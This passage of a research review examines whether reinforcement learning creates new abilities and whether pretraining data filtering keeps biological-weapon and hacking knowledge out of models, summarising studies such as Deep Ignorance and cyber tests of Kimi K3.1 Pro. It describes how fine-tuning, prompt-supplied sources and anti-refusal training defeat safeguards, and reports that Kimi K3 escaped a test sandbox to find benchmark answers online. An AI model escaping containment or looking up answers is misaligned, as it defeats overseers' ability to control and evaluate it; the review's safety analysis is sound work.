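| 20 | 0.0001% | 727,000 | 12% | 6 |

At 20 steps, the weaker model would fail almost any test that a researcher could realistically run, although it can do every step. This calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model knows which step comes next. Real steps are not independent, because a model may correct an earlier mistake, or misread the problem at the start and get everything after that wrong.

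In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea with four symbol systems, invented so that the models could not have memorised the answers. One was based on a simplified Enigma machine and another on a Rubik's Cube. The researchers trained models with RLVR on 12,800 single-step problems and tested them on 800 problems of two to five steps. Of the test problems that a base model had failed in all 128 attempts, the trained model solved 22.6% in at least an eighth of its attempts. On that 22.6%, its average success rate was about 60%. Multiplying a model's success rates on the individual steps predicted its success on the whole problem well, with correlations of 0.69 to 0.96.

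Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability, but Yue and colleagues might not. In Wang and colleagues' example, a model with a 30% success rate on each of five steps solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row, but a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,024 attempts. The base models could therefore probably already solve some of the newly solvable problems, given enough attempts. In the experiment, Llama and Gemma models also got worse at some single steps they had previously done well, which matches some of the narrowing that Yue and colleagues reported.

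Rare successes matter during training too. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR, the model attempts each problem several times and the algorithm gives each attempt a score, called its advantage:

A = (r − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

The reward r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. With two successes in eight attempts, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6, and training makes the successful text more likely. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, because every score is zero.

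If a model solves ten-step problems 0.1% of the time and makes eight attempts at each, it will solve about 0.8% of them at least once. Out of 10,000 such problems, it could learn from about 80. If the problems had 20 steps, it would probably solve none. But training on shorter problems can make the model good enough to solve some longer ones, and a developer can repeat the process as the model improves.

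Cai and colleagues got past the barrier by adding a few worked solutions from outside the model. In each of three rounds, they fine-tuned a model on 20 solutions to problems at or just beyond the limit of its ability, then ran RLVR. Across five models and three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points.

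### Experiments with known training data

It is hard to tell whether a skill is new to a model when nobody knows exactly what its pretraining text contained. Several groups have therefore used artificial tasks, where they control what the model has learned.

Abdulsalam and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on invented rules for replacing strings of letters, one replacement at a time. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for reducing long strings to a single target letter. Solutions to the harder problems would not fit within the model's 256-token output limit if written one replacement at a time. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each. Afterward, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts, because it had learned to combine replacements into single moves, which pretraining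 had not included. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", the model could turn "bae" into "a" in one move.

A repeat of the experiment used Qwen3-4B, a much larger pretrained model, to simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at four levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Before, it had rarely solved any within 1,024. On seven of nine circuits, it also correctly used a simplification that it had not been shown or required to use. This is strong evidence that reinforcement learning can build new procedures. However, the length of the models' output was capped, and with more room to write, the models before this training might have solved some of these problems one step at a time.

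Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, got a very different result. Their models had to write a program, in a language of 119 operations, from three examples of how it changed a coloured grid. Models fine-tuned on single-operation programs and then trained with reinforcement learning solved at most 1% of two-operation tasks, even with 64 attempts. Adding 100 two-operation examples to the fine-tuning data raised this to 18%, and 250 examples raised it to 34%. The added examples worked well only when no simpler program could produce the same grid changes. Reinforcement learning on a model fine-tuned with 100 such examples raised its success rate by about two percentage points at 64 attempts and had no detectable effect at 512.

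This result probably differs from Wang and colleagues' because the tasks differ. Wang and colleagues' problems state which operations to carry out, so a model that does each step more accurately gets more answers right. Ma and Anand's models had to work out which operations explained the examples, and a model that has learned to write only one operation will rarely try the right pair.

Other experiments suggest that new strategies are harder to gain than reliability. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) fine-tuned versions of a small model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or either way at random. After reinforcement learning on harder puzzles, the version that knew both methods learned to choose the right one and got at least 95% correct. Versions that knew only one method levelled off at about 50–60%, and no new method appeared. *OMEGA*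 (2025) reports that models trained on two mathematical skills separately usually failed when a problem needed both, and that their accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

Practice on combining steps seems to help a system solve unfamiliar problems. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026), reinforcement learning on three-step problems improved accuracy on unfamiliar four-step problems by 37.8 points, while the same amount of practice on single steps improved it by 10 points.

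*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) offers the most convincing explanation of the disagreement. The researchers pretrained small models on problems with two to ten arithmetic operations. On problems in that range, reinforcement learning improved the first attempt but did not increase the share solved within 128 attempts. On longer problems, it increased that share by as much as 42% when the model practised on problems it could already solve occasionally, but not when the practice problems were much too hard. Yue and colleagues mostly used standard mathematics and programming tests, which pretraining covers heavily, so we would expect them to see mainly improvements in existing skills.

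When reinforcement learning begins may also matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that applying it directly to a pretraining snapshot improved results on school mathematics, both on the first attempt and over 32 attempts. When fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning only made the model better at what it could already do. Thirty-two attempts are too few to show that the snapshot had lacked the ability altogether.

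### When sharpening amounts to a new ability

Whether greater reliability counts as a new ability depends partly on what the user can check. Before RLVR, Qwen2.5-7B solved 69% of the unseen problems within 256 attempts, but a user without an answer key would have had to find the correct answer among 256 candidates. For a user who can read only one answer, the rise from 10% to 28% on the first attempt is a large gain. A user with a perfect verifier and plenty of computation gained almost nothing except lower computing costs.

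At one cent per attempt, a user with the weaker model in the earlier table would need to spend about $7 for an even chance of completing the ten-step task, about $7,000 for the 20-step task, and about $7 million for a 30-step task. Some tasks also allow only one attempt. For example, a failed break-in may alert the target. For safety purposes, it seems sensible to count a gain as a new ability if the base model would have needed more attempts, or better checking, than a realistic attacker could manage. By that standard, RLVR can create abilities even if Yue and colleagues are right about what it does to the model.

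### Why a new proof would not settle the dispute

If a language model proves a theorem nobody had proved before, its output has gone beyond its training data. The proof alone does not show where the ability came from. Pretraining could have supplied the techniques, and reinforcement learning could have made the model reliable enough to use them in a very long argument. Inference-time search could have tried many approaches and kept those that a proof checker accepted. To separate these contributions, researchers would need to know what was in the training data and run the model from before reinforcement learning with the same amount of computation.

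### What this means for data curation

If RLVR only sharpens existing abilities, filtering the pretraining data also limits what the model can do after RLVR. A developer could estimate that limit by giving the base model hundreds of attempts at each dangerous task. They would also have to filter the data for fine-tuning and distillation, because both can add abilities. Cai and colleagues' results suggest that very few worked examples may be enough to raise the limit.

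If reinforcement learning can build new procedures, filtering the pretraining data controls only the parts they are built from. Abdulsalam and colleagues' model learned shortcuts that appeared nowhere in its pretraining data, so a filter could not have removed them. Curation still had some effect. The model developed far fewer shortcuts when the researchers showed fewer reductions in sequence, while keeping the total number of reductions about the same. A developer who wanted to prevent a procedure might therefore have to remove connected examples of its parts, many of which would be harmless and useful for other things.

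Zhang and colleagues found some support for filtering. They tested whether reinforcement learning could help models apply arithmetic skills to a new kind of story problem. It failed when simple examples of the new kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, but worked when they made up 1%. A filter that lets a little through may therefore still be effective. However, 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining text would be 55 billion tokens, probably far more than exists on any narrow dangerous subject. The experiment also used models with only 100 million parameters, and larger ones may need much less exposure.

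Whichever side is right, reinforcement learning can't supply information that neither the model nor its training environment contains. For example, a model can work out how many isomers decane has, but not the catalogue number a supplier has assigned to it. Filtering should therefore work best against facts that a model can neither derive nor discover by trial and error. It should work worst against skills such as finding software flaws, where a model can build on ordinary programming knowledge and a computer can check each attempt.

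## Does filtering the training data keep dangerous knowledge out?

Filtering keeps most of the targeted facts out of the small models that researchers have tested. Retraining can restore those facts, but much more slowly than it undoes safeguards added after pretraining. A filtered model can still use the facts when someone supplies them. The most detailed evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project by the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

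### How the filter works

O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that know nothing about the biology behind biological weapons. To study this safely, they used a benchmark called WMDP, which tests knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to the dangerous kind, such as laboratory methods in virology. Its biology part comes with 24,453 scientific papers on those subjects, which gave them clear examples of what to remove from the training data.

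The filter has two stages. The first flags any document that contains at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model picked out of the papers. This plain text search takes almost no compute, but it is crude, because the list includes terms like "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine" that appear in plenty of harmless text. On a varied set of labelled documents, it caught 98% of those on the target subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were about something else.

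The second stage is a classifier, a small model trained to sort documents into categories. It reads only the flagged documents and clears the ones that look harmless. Most documents never reach it, so the whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The researchers then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text each, varying only the data. The "strong" filter used the word list alone and removed 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The "weak" filter did the same in pretraining but added the classifier in mid-training, where it removed 4.96% of documents. Most of the removed text was probably harmless. Another version of the filter removed only documents that the classifier rated at least 50% likely to be on the target subject, which came to 0.94% of pretraining documents.

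### What the filtered models knew

WMDP's questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores about 25%, but always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. Three other language models each got at least half of the questions right when shown only the options. O'Brien and colleagues discarded the 405 questions that all three got right this way and kept the other 868.

They also made a fill-in version with 1,076 questions. They measure the probability the model assigns to each of the four answers, adjust for length, and count the question as correct if the right answer scores highest. Guessing still scores 25%, but the model never sees the options side by side, so it can't compare them to find the odd one out.

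| Training data | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, fill-in | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the fill-in test, the unfiltered model scored 11 points above guessing, and filtering removed nearly all of that lead. On the multiple-choice test, filtering removed only about half of an 18-point lead, perhaps because the test still allowed some shortcuts. The weak filter did not lower overall performance on the general tests, and the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by less than two points.

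These differences are modest because the unfiltered model didn't know much biology. The researchers stopped adding training once it passed 50% on the full set of WMDP biology questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size, scores 72%. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a weak model near chance, but it doesn't show how much a better-trained model would learn from the remaining text.

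O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology by adding rewritten papers full of errors to the mid-training text. This did not help beyond filtering, and on most tests it was more likely to raise the models' scores than lower them. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to guess better.

In the same month, Anthropic published a similar experiment on its own models, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), which removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss in general knowledge, code or prose. The paper reports this as a 33% reduction because it counts only accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing, which fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. Someone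 who always picked the longest answer on the biology questions would score higher than both models, so this is a small effect on models that could barely do the test. Anthropic later decided against relying on filtering.

Chen and colleagues' most useful finding may be that it is hard to tell a good filter from a bad one. They compared several classifiers on documents written by a language model. The best was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions. It was too expensive to run on all the training text, so they used it as a second step after a cheaper classifier. The model trained on the resulting data scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The cheaper classifier worked better alone. They think this may be because real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents. If so, a developer can't be sure that a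 filter works without training a model on the filtered text.

### Retraining a filtered model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps (updates of the weights), or about 305 million tokens. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, which earlier tests had found among the most tamper-resistant methods developers can apply to a finished model.

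*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) introduced circuit breaking, a method of training a model so that text on a harmful subject produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before. The model can then no longer answer sensibly on that subject. A second part of the training keeps the activity for harmless text as it was.

Before any tampering, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the fill-in test. It soon failed under fine-tuning, with the model's score returning to that of the unprotected model. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking, though it didn't raise the filtered models' scores. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered model after the full fine-tuning run on the WMDP papers.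 They withstood more than ten times as many steps as earlier safeguards, which had usually failed within a few hundred.

The filtered models' scores rose during fine-tuning, so Casper went too far in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) by saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". EleutherAI more carefully claims tamper resistance rather than robustness, and expects that enough good data would defeat the filter.

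The computation for such an attack is cheap. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs would cost about $50. They treat such a run as enough to reverse the safeguard. The filtered models had not fully caught up with unfiltered ones by the end of the run, but someone who can afford its 10,000 steps can probably afford 50,000.

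O'Brien and colleagues accept this and argue that the harder part is getting the right text. Building the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to collect than a harmless stand-in. The argument is fair for an attacker with no expertise, but a classifier that can find dangerous papers to delete can also find them for someone who wants to train on them, so published material may become cheaper to collect as filters improve.

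### Supplying the missing source

A user may not need to retrain the model to get around filtering. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 abstracts from biology papers in the WMDP collection. They asked for questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Each model answered the questions twice, first closed-book and then with the abstract in its prompt.

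The filtered models scored close to chance on the closed-book test but did almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book version. EleutherAI suggests that the small remaining gap may arise because the best answers draw on both the source and what the model already knows.

When the researchers applied circuit breaking to the filtered models, the models mostly failed to answer even with the abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking disrupts any processing of the subject, so it matters little whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. The two methods therefore partly compensate for each other's weaknesses, since filtering withstands fine-tuning and circuit breaking still works when the information is supplied in the prompt.

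No defence the researchers tested, including the combination of filtering and circuit breaking, held once they had fine-tuned a model and then given it the abstract. Fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied the information the filter had taken out. Anyone with the weights can do both, so circuit breaking gives an open-weight model little protection against a determined user.

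O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper can also read it, in which case the model adds little. That is true when a single abstract contains the answer, but it would be much less true of a task that requires finding, understanding and combining many papers. The open-book test does not measure performance on such tasks. Its questions were easy by design, so the results show that a filtered model can pick out a fact from an unfamiliar text, but not whether it could plan an experiment with what it has read.

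The same result is useful to a company that keeps its weights private. The company could filter dangerous material out of the training data, then connect the model to a restricted library for trusted users, such as vaccine researchers. The model could use the library to help them but would lack that knowledge when serving everyone else, provided that other users couldn't put the same papers into the prompt.

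### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or remove a whole document, even if only one sentence in it is dangerous. Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving the related subject of biology. They chose medicine because small models can learn enough of it for the effect of filtering to be measurable. A classifier marked each medical token in the training text. In one version, the model could still read these tokens but was not trained to predict them. In the stronger version, a blank marker replaced them.

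Removing tokens damaged models' knowledge of biology less than removing documents did, for the same loss of medical knowledge. Rathi and Radford compared the methods at different model sizes by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as a filtered one. To match their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model would need about 1/30 of the computation if documents had been removed and about 1/7,000 if tokens had been removed. The largest token-filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams.

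Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found the same pattern in protein models, which learn from amino acid sequences roughly as language models learn from text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. They also cite work that found this trend in language models of up to 5 billion parameters.

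This is encouraging for filtering, but it describes only the gap between models of the same size. The filtered models also improve as they grow, but more slowly. Maiwald and colleagues' filtered models got better at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but they gained only about 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered models did. A large filtered model could therefore know more about a dangerous subject than a small unfiltered one. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a lot from the few examples that the filter misses, or from a few documents that a search tool finds.

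A filter will always miss some dangerous examples. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their classifier's labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing everything that looks even slightly suspicious. This worked in their experiments, especially in larger models, but it made the models somewhat worse at everything else.

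In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents from the training text of a model with about one billion parameters. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens of medical papers, the model predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. O'Brien and colleagues' models had not caught up after about 3,000 times as much text. The results probably differ mainly because the tests did. A model can get much better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, while answering the WMDP questions requires particular facts. The models in *DETER* were also smaller and the filtered subject was broader. The number of tokens a filter withstands is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which test was used.

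On this easier measure, filtering documents was also only slightly better than unlearning. Rathi and Radford needed 1.5 times as many tokens to retrain their largest document-filtered model as to retrain one treated with a common unlearning method. With token removal, they needed 13 times as many.

Glarou and Jaggi got much better results by combining document filtering with a second method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed medical documents. The billion-parameter model then needed about 2.1 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, and it lost little general ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how to steer the knowledge into particular parameters during training so that the developer can delete those parameters afterwards. One training run then produces both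 a full model and a restricted one.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model that knows little about a subject can still learn to recognise and refuse questions about it, but in one test this depended on how its training data was filtered. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer others normally, then tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

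Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the token-filtered model only has to separate words it was trained to predict from words it wasn't. This distinction is easy to make but rough. When they tested how well the models' internal representations distinguished text on neurology from text on infectious disease, the filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one. A developer could probably teach a filtered model to refuse all of a removed subject, but would find it hard to make it refuse one branch and discuss another.

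### Why facts are easier to filter than dispositions

Filtering works much less well against dispositions, such as the tendency to write insults or comply with harmful requests. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained billion-parameter models on different proportions of toxic text. More toxic text made the models more toxic before treatment, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. The models had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity that the researchers could target. After treatment, the models trained on toxic text had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability.

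O'Brien and colleagues found a similar weakness in two 1.7-billion-parameter models from *Safety Pretraining* (2025) that had learned to follow instructions. One had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content. This filtered model was only slightly harder to turn harmful by fine-tuning, and it was much easier to turn harmful by putting examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on how much precise information a behaviour needs. A particular mutation in a particular virus appears in few documents, and a model that has read none of them can't easily guess it. This fits Ruis and colleagues' finding that a model's factual answers often depend on documents that state the answer. Complying with harmful requests needs no special information, because any model that has learned to answer questions has learned most of what it needs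 to answer harmful ones. Insults also consist of ordinary words that no filter would remove.

The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it directly. A direct test would filter both a set of facts and a disposition from the same training text and attack the resulting models in the same way. The existing comparison is between models that differ in size, training and the attacks used on them.

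If this is right, developers who want to change a model's disposition should add training text as well as remove it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) describes one way to do this, by turning the most harmful documents into pairs of requests and refusals and mixing them into the pretraining text. Under ordinary use, the finished model was safest when this began midway through pretraining.

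### How far the evidence reaches

The largest language model of publicly known size in these experiments has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on a tenth as much text as Olmo 3. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their own models to follow instructions or use tools. They tested knowledge of single facts, while making a weapon would also require planning, practical skill and the ability to correct mistakes. Real dangerous knowledge is also less clearly bounded than a benchmark, since much of it has legitimate uses. O'Brien has since reassessed this line of work in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*.

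None of these studies trained a filtered model to reason at length, which is their biggest gap on the question of inference-time search. The fill-in test compares the probabilities of four answers without any reasoning beforehand. Gekhman and colleagues' results on reasoning and recall suggest that a filtered model that seems to lack dangerous knowledge might recall more of it after writing out related facts. It might also infer some of the missing facts from the biology that the filter left in.

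## Can a capable model recover what was filtered out?

A capable model can often recover what was filtered out, though how easily depends on the subject. It can look up the missing information, which works well for published facts; infer it from what the filter left in, which has so far worked mainly on simple puzzles; or generalise from a related skill that the developer wanted to keep, which works well for hacking. The main example of generalising is Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which stayed good at hacking after Moonshot removed hacking material from part of its training.

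### Looking it up

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could answer questions about biology papers when the researchers put the abstract in the prompt. An agent with a browser can find the abstract on its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, cites online retrieval as one reason training-time measures can't guarantee that a model stays ignorant.

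Some researchers even want models to depend on outside sources. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events in the pretraining text with placeholders, so the model learns to read without learning who did what. When someone uses the model, software makes the same replacements in the question and any source supplied with it, then restores the names in the answer. Gaps in stored knowledge don't handicap a model built to work this way, whether the user's purpose is good or bad.

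A developer can withhold the browser, but this works only if the model stays within its restrictions. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, escaped from a test sandbox (a closed-off computing environment) and found a benchmark's answers online.

OpenAI tested how browser access affected a partly filtered model before it released the open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a skilled attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger model. They assumed the attacker could not build such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars retraining it. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data and also cut several general biology datasets by about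 half.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero. They then trained it to answer biology questions by alternating between reasoning and searching with a web browser. The training material included laboratory protocols with errors that another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted for gpt-oss to find.

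The retrained model did much better on many biology tests. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the browser and the removal of refusals, though they don't say how much each contributed. The model scored about the same as o3 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, but did worse than o3 on all but one of the tests that OpenAI ran itself. It also fell well short of human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the model remained below the "High" level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

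The study found no clear benefit from halving the biology data. OpenAI's o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved, scored about the same as gpt-oss on general tests. After both models had the same training against refusals, they also scored about the same on biology. The better results from *Deep Ignorance* are consistent with this, because halving the data is a much weaker treatment than removing it. If a hundred documents state a fact, halving leaves fifty that still do. Wallace and colleagues also concluded, more hopefully, that an attacker might gain little from simply training the model on more biology.

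Extra computation did not make up for the lack of a browser. The researchers had many copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but scores stopped improving. Majority voting can correct careless mistakes but can't supply a fact that most of the copies lack.

### Inferring it from what remains

A filter removes documents that state a fact, but other documents may imply it. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model can learn a fact that no single training document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on the distances between five unnamed cities and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. One example gave the distance from "City 50337" to Sydney as 16,900 kilometres. Many places lie that far from Sydney, but enough such distances identify the city as Paris.

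The researchers then asked the model to name the unnamed cities, with no distances in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. It was right 56% of the time on average. It could also often pick out a typical local food from a list that included food from neighbouring countries. In other experiments, models learned a coin's bias from individual flips, and functions such as x + 14 from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were given.

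This was a striking result in 2024, but recovering a filtered fact is harder. The model already knew where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to learn which place the label referred to. It also had about 5,000 training examples for each city, all pointing to the same answer. Clues to a filtered fact would be scattered among trillions of tokens about other things, and some would be misleading. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage the more complex inferences that matter for safety.

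Later tests cover more kinds of inference but are not much closer to testing dangerous knowledge. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes work in which models trained only to choose risky options later described themselves as risky. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could use facts from earlier training to work out which fictional persona had produced a text, while the smaller GPT-4o mini could not. If larger models are generally better at this, a filter that works on a small model may leave enough clues for a large one to infer what was removed.

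O'Brien and colleagues' strongly filtered model offers some evidence against recovery. It scored no better than chance on the fill-in test, even though its training text still included general biology. But the model was small and could not reason at length before answering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from the harmless data that a filter lets through.

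### Generalising from ordinary programming skill

In 2025, gpt-oss seemed weak at hacking. Wallace and colleagues trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text, but its score on professional-level challenges barely changed. They gave it a browser that blocked sites with published solutions. It didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing found something useful in only 4%.

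It failed mostly for reasons that had little to do with security, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, overlooking hints, and giving up on promising approaches too early. Developers of ordinary coding agents work hard to fix these same faults, so improving those agents was likely to make them better at hacking too.

This appears to have happened with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot released the model in October 2026 and published its weights the following month. The company's Kimi blog describes it as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. According to Maier's summary in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot reported that the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as post-training increased. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general mid-training data and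 to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

Moonshot then used its own unpublished test to compare the released model with a version trained without the removals. The tasks involve recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the usual protections switched on. A model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and has three attempts to make the program run code the model supplies. Constantin also gives scores for K3 and for V4.1-Flash, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

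| Model | Score | Equivalent out of 21 tasks | Implied success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 | 48% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% | 19 | 54% |

The last column assumes that every model had three attempts, that the attempts were independent and that all the tasks were equally hard. For the released model, 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.81, which makes p about 0.43. The number of attempts it would need to reach 90.5% is then:

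k = ln(1 − 0.905) / ln(1 − 0.425) ≈ 4.3

Four attempts would raise the attacker's chance of success to 89%, and five would raise it to 94%. On these assumptions, an attacker could make up for the filtering with one or two extra attempts, and could easily check each attempt by seeing whether the code ran.

The assumptions are rough, and the most doubtful is that all the tasks are equally hard. In the extreme case, the released model might always solve the same 17 tasks and never the other four, so more attempts would not raise its score above 81%. Iyengar's results on mathematics problems show how badly an average can mislead in this way. It is also doubtful that attempts are independent. An attacker who learns from a failed attempt would need fewer attempts than the formula gives, but if the failure alerts the target, the attacker might not get another.

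The test also appears to be very small. All four scores match a whole number of tasks out of 21, and they could not all occur in a test of 50 or 100 tasks. If there were 21, the model solved two fewer tasks after the removals, and two equally good models could easily differ by that much by chance. Maier calls the effect "measurable but limited", but the test may be too small to measure it.

The improvement over K3 is much too large to be luck. The released model's solve rate was 48 percentage points higher than K3's, and the rate for the version with the security data was 57 points higher. So about five-sixths of the gain came without the data that Moonshot had identified as its source. General programming practice is the most likely explanation, because fixing a bug and writing an exploit both require reading unfamiliar code, working out what it does, running it and learning from the errors.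 K3's low starting point is also credible, since a UK and US government assessment gave it an overall score of 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

However, Moonshot's experiment was only a partial test of filtering. According to Maier, the company removed material from mid-training and reinforcement learning, so K3 kept whatever it had learned about security in pretraining. The filter may also have missed a lot. A stricter one might have worked better, though it would probably have made K3 worse at ordinary coding, because a lot of everyday programming text discusses bugs and how to avoid them.

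Moonshot's stated aim was also modest. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aimed not to release weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's own figures, the removals put K3.1 Pro just below DeepSeek's model instead of just above it. That might meet a standard based on what other models can already do, but it does little to show whether the model is safe to release.

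The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested K3.1 Pro on three new cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026.

*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Every machine on the network ran antivirus software. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network with no password, K3.1 Pro succeeded once in ten attempts and Mythos 5 never did. A successful run cost about $42. Neither model broke into the third network, which had no known weakness, in 12 attempts each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models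 broke into it on every run they completed.

AISI's tests show that K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released after the removals, can carry out long attacks on its own. AISI used the model as Moonshot supplies it, and the model refused none of the tasks. The test networks had no defenders responding to alarms, so real attacks would be harder. The results can't show how much the removals achieved, because AISI did not test exploit writing and had no unfiltered version for comparison.

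### Why Anthropic did not rely on filtering

Developers were already arguing about recovery before Moonshot's release. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, explained on social media in 2026 why the company had not relied on filtering to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Wei accepted that filtering has an unusual advantage, because if a model doesn't know about a dangerous subject, it matters much less whether someone tricks it or steals its weights.

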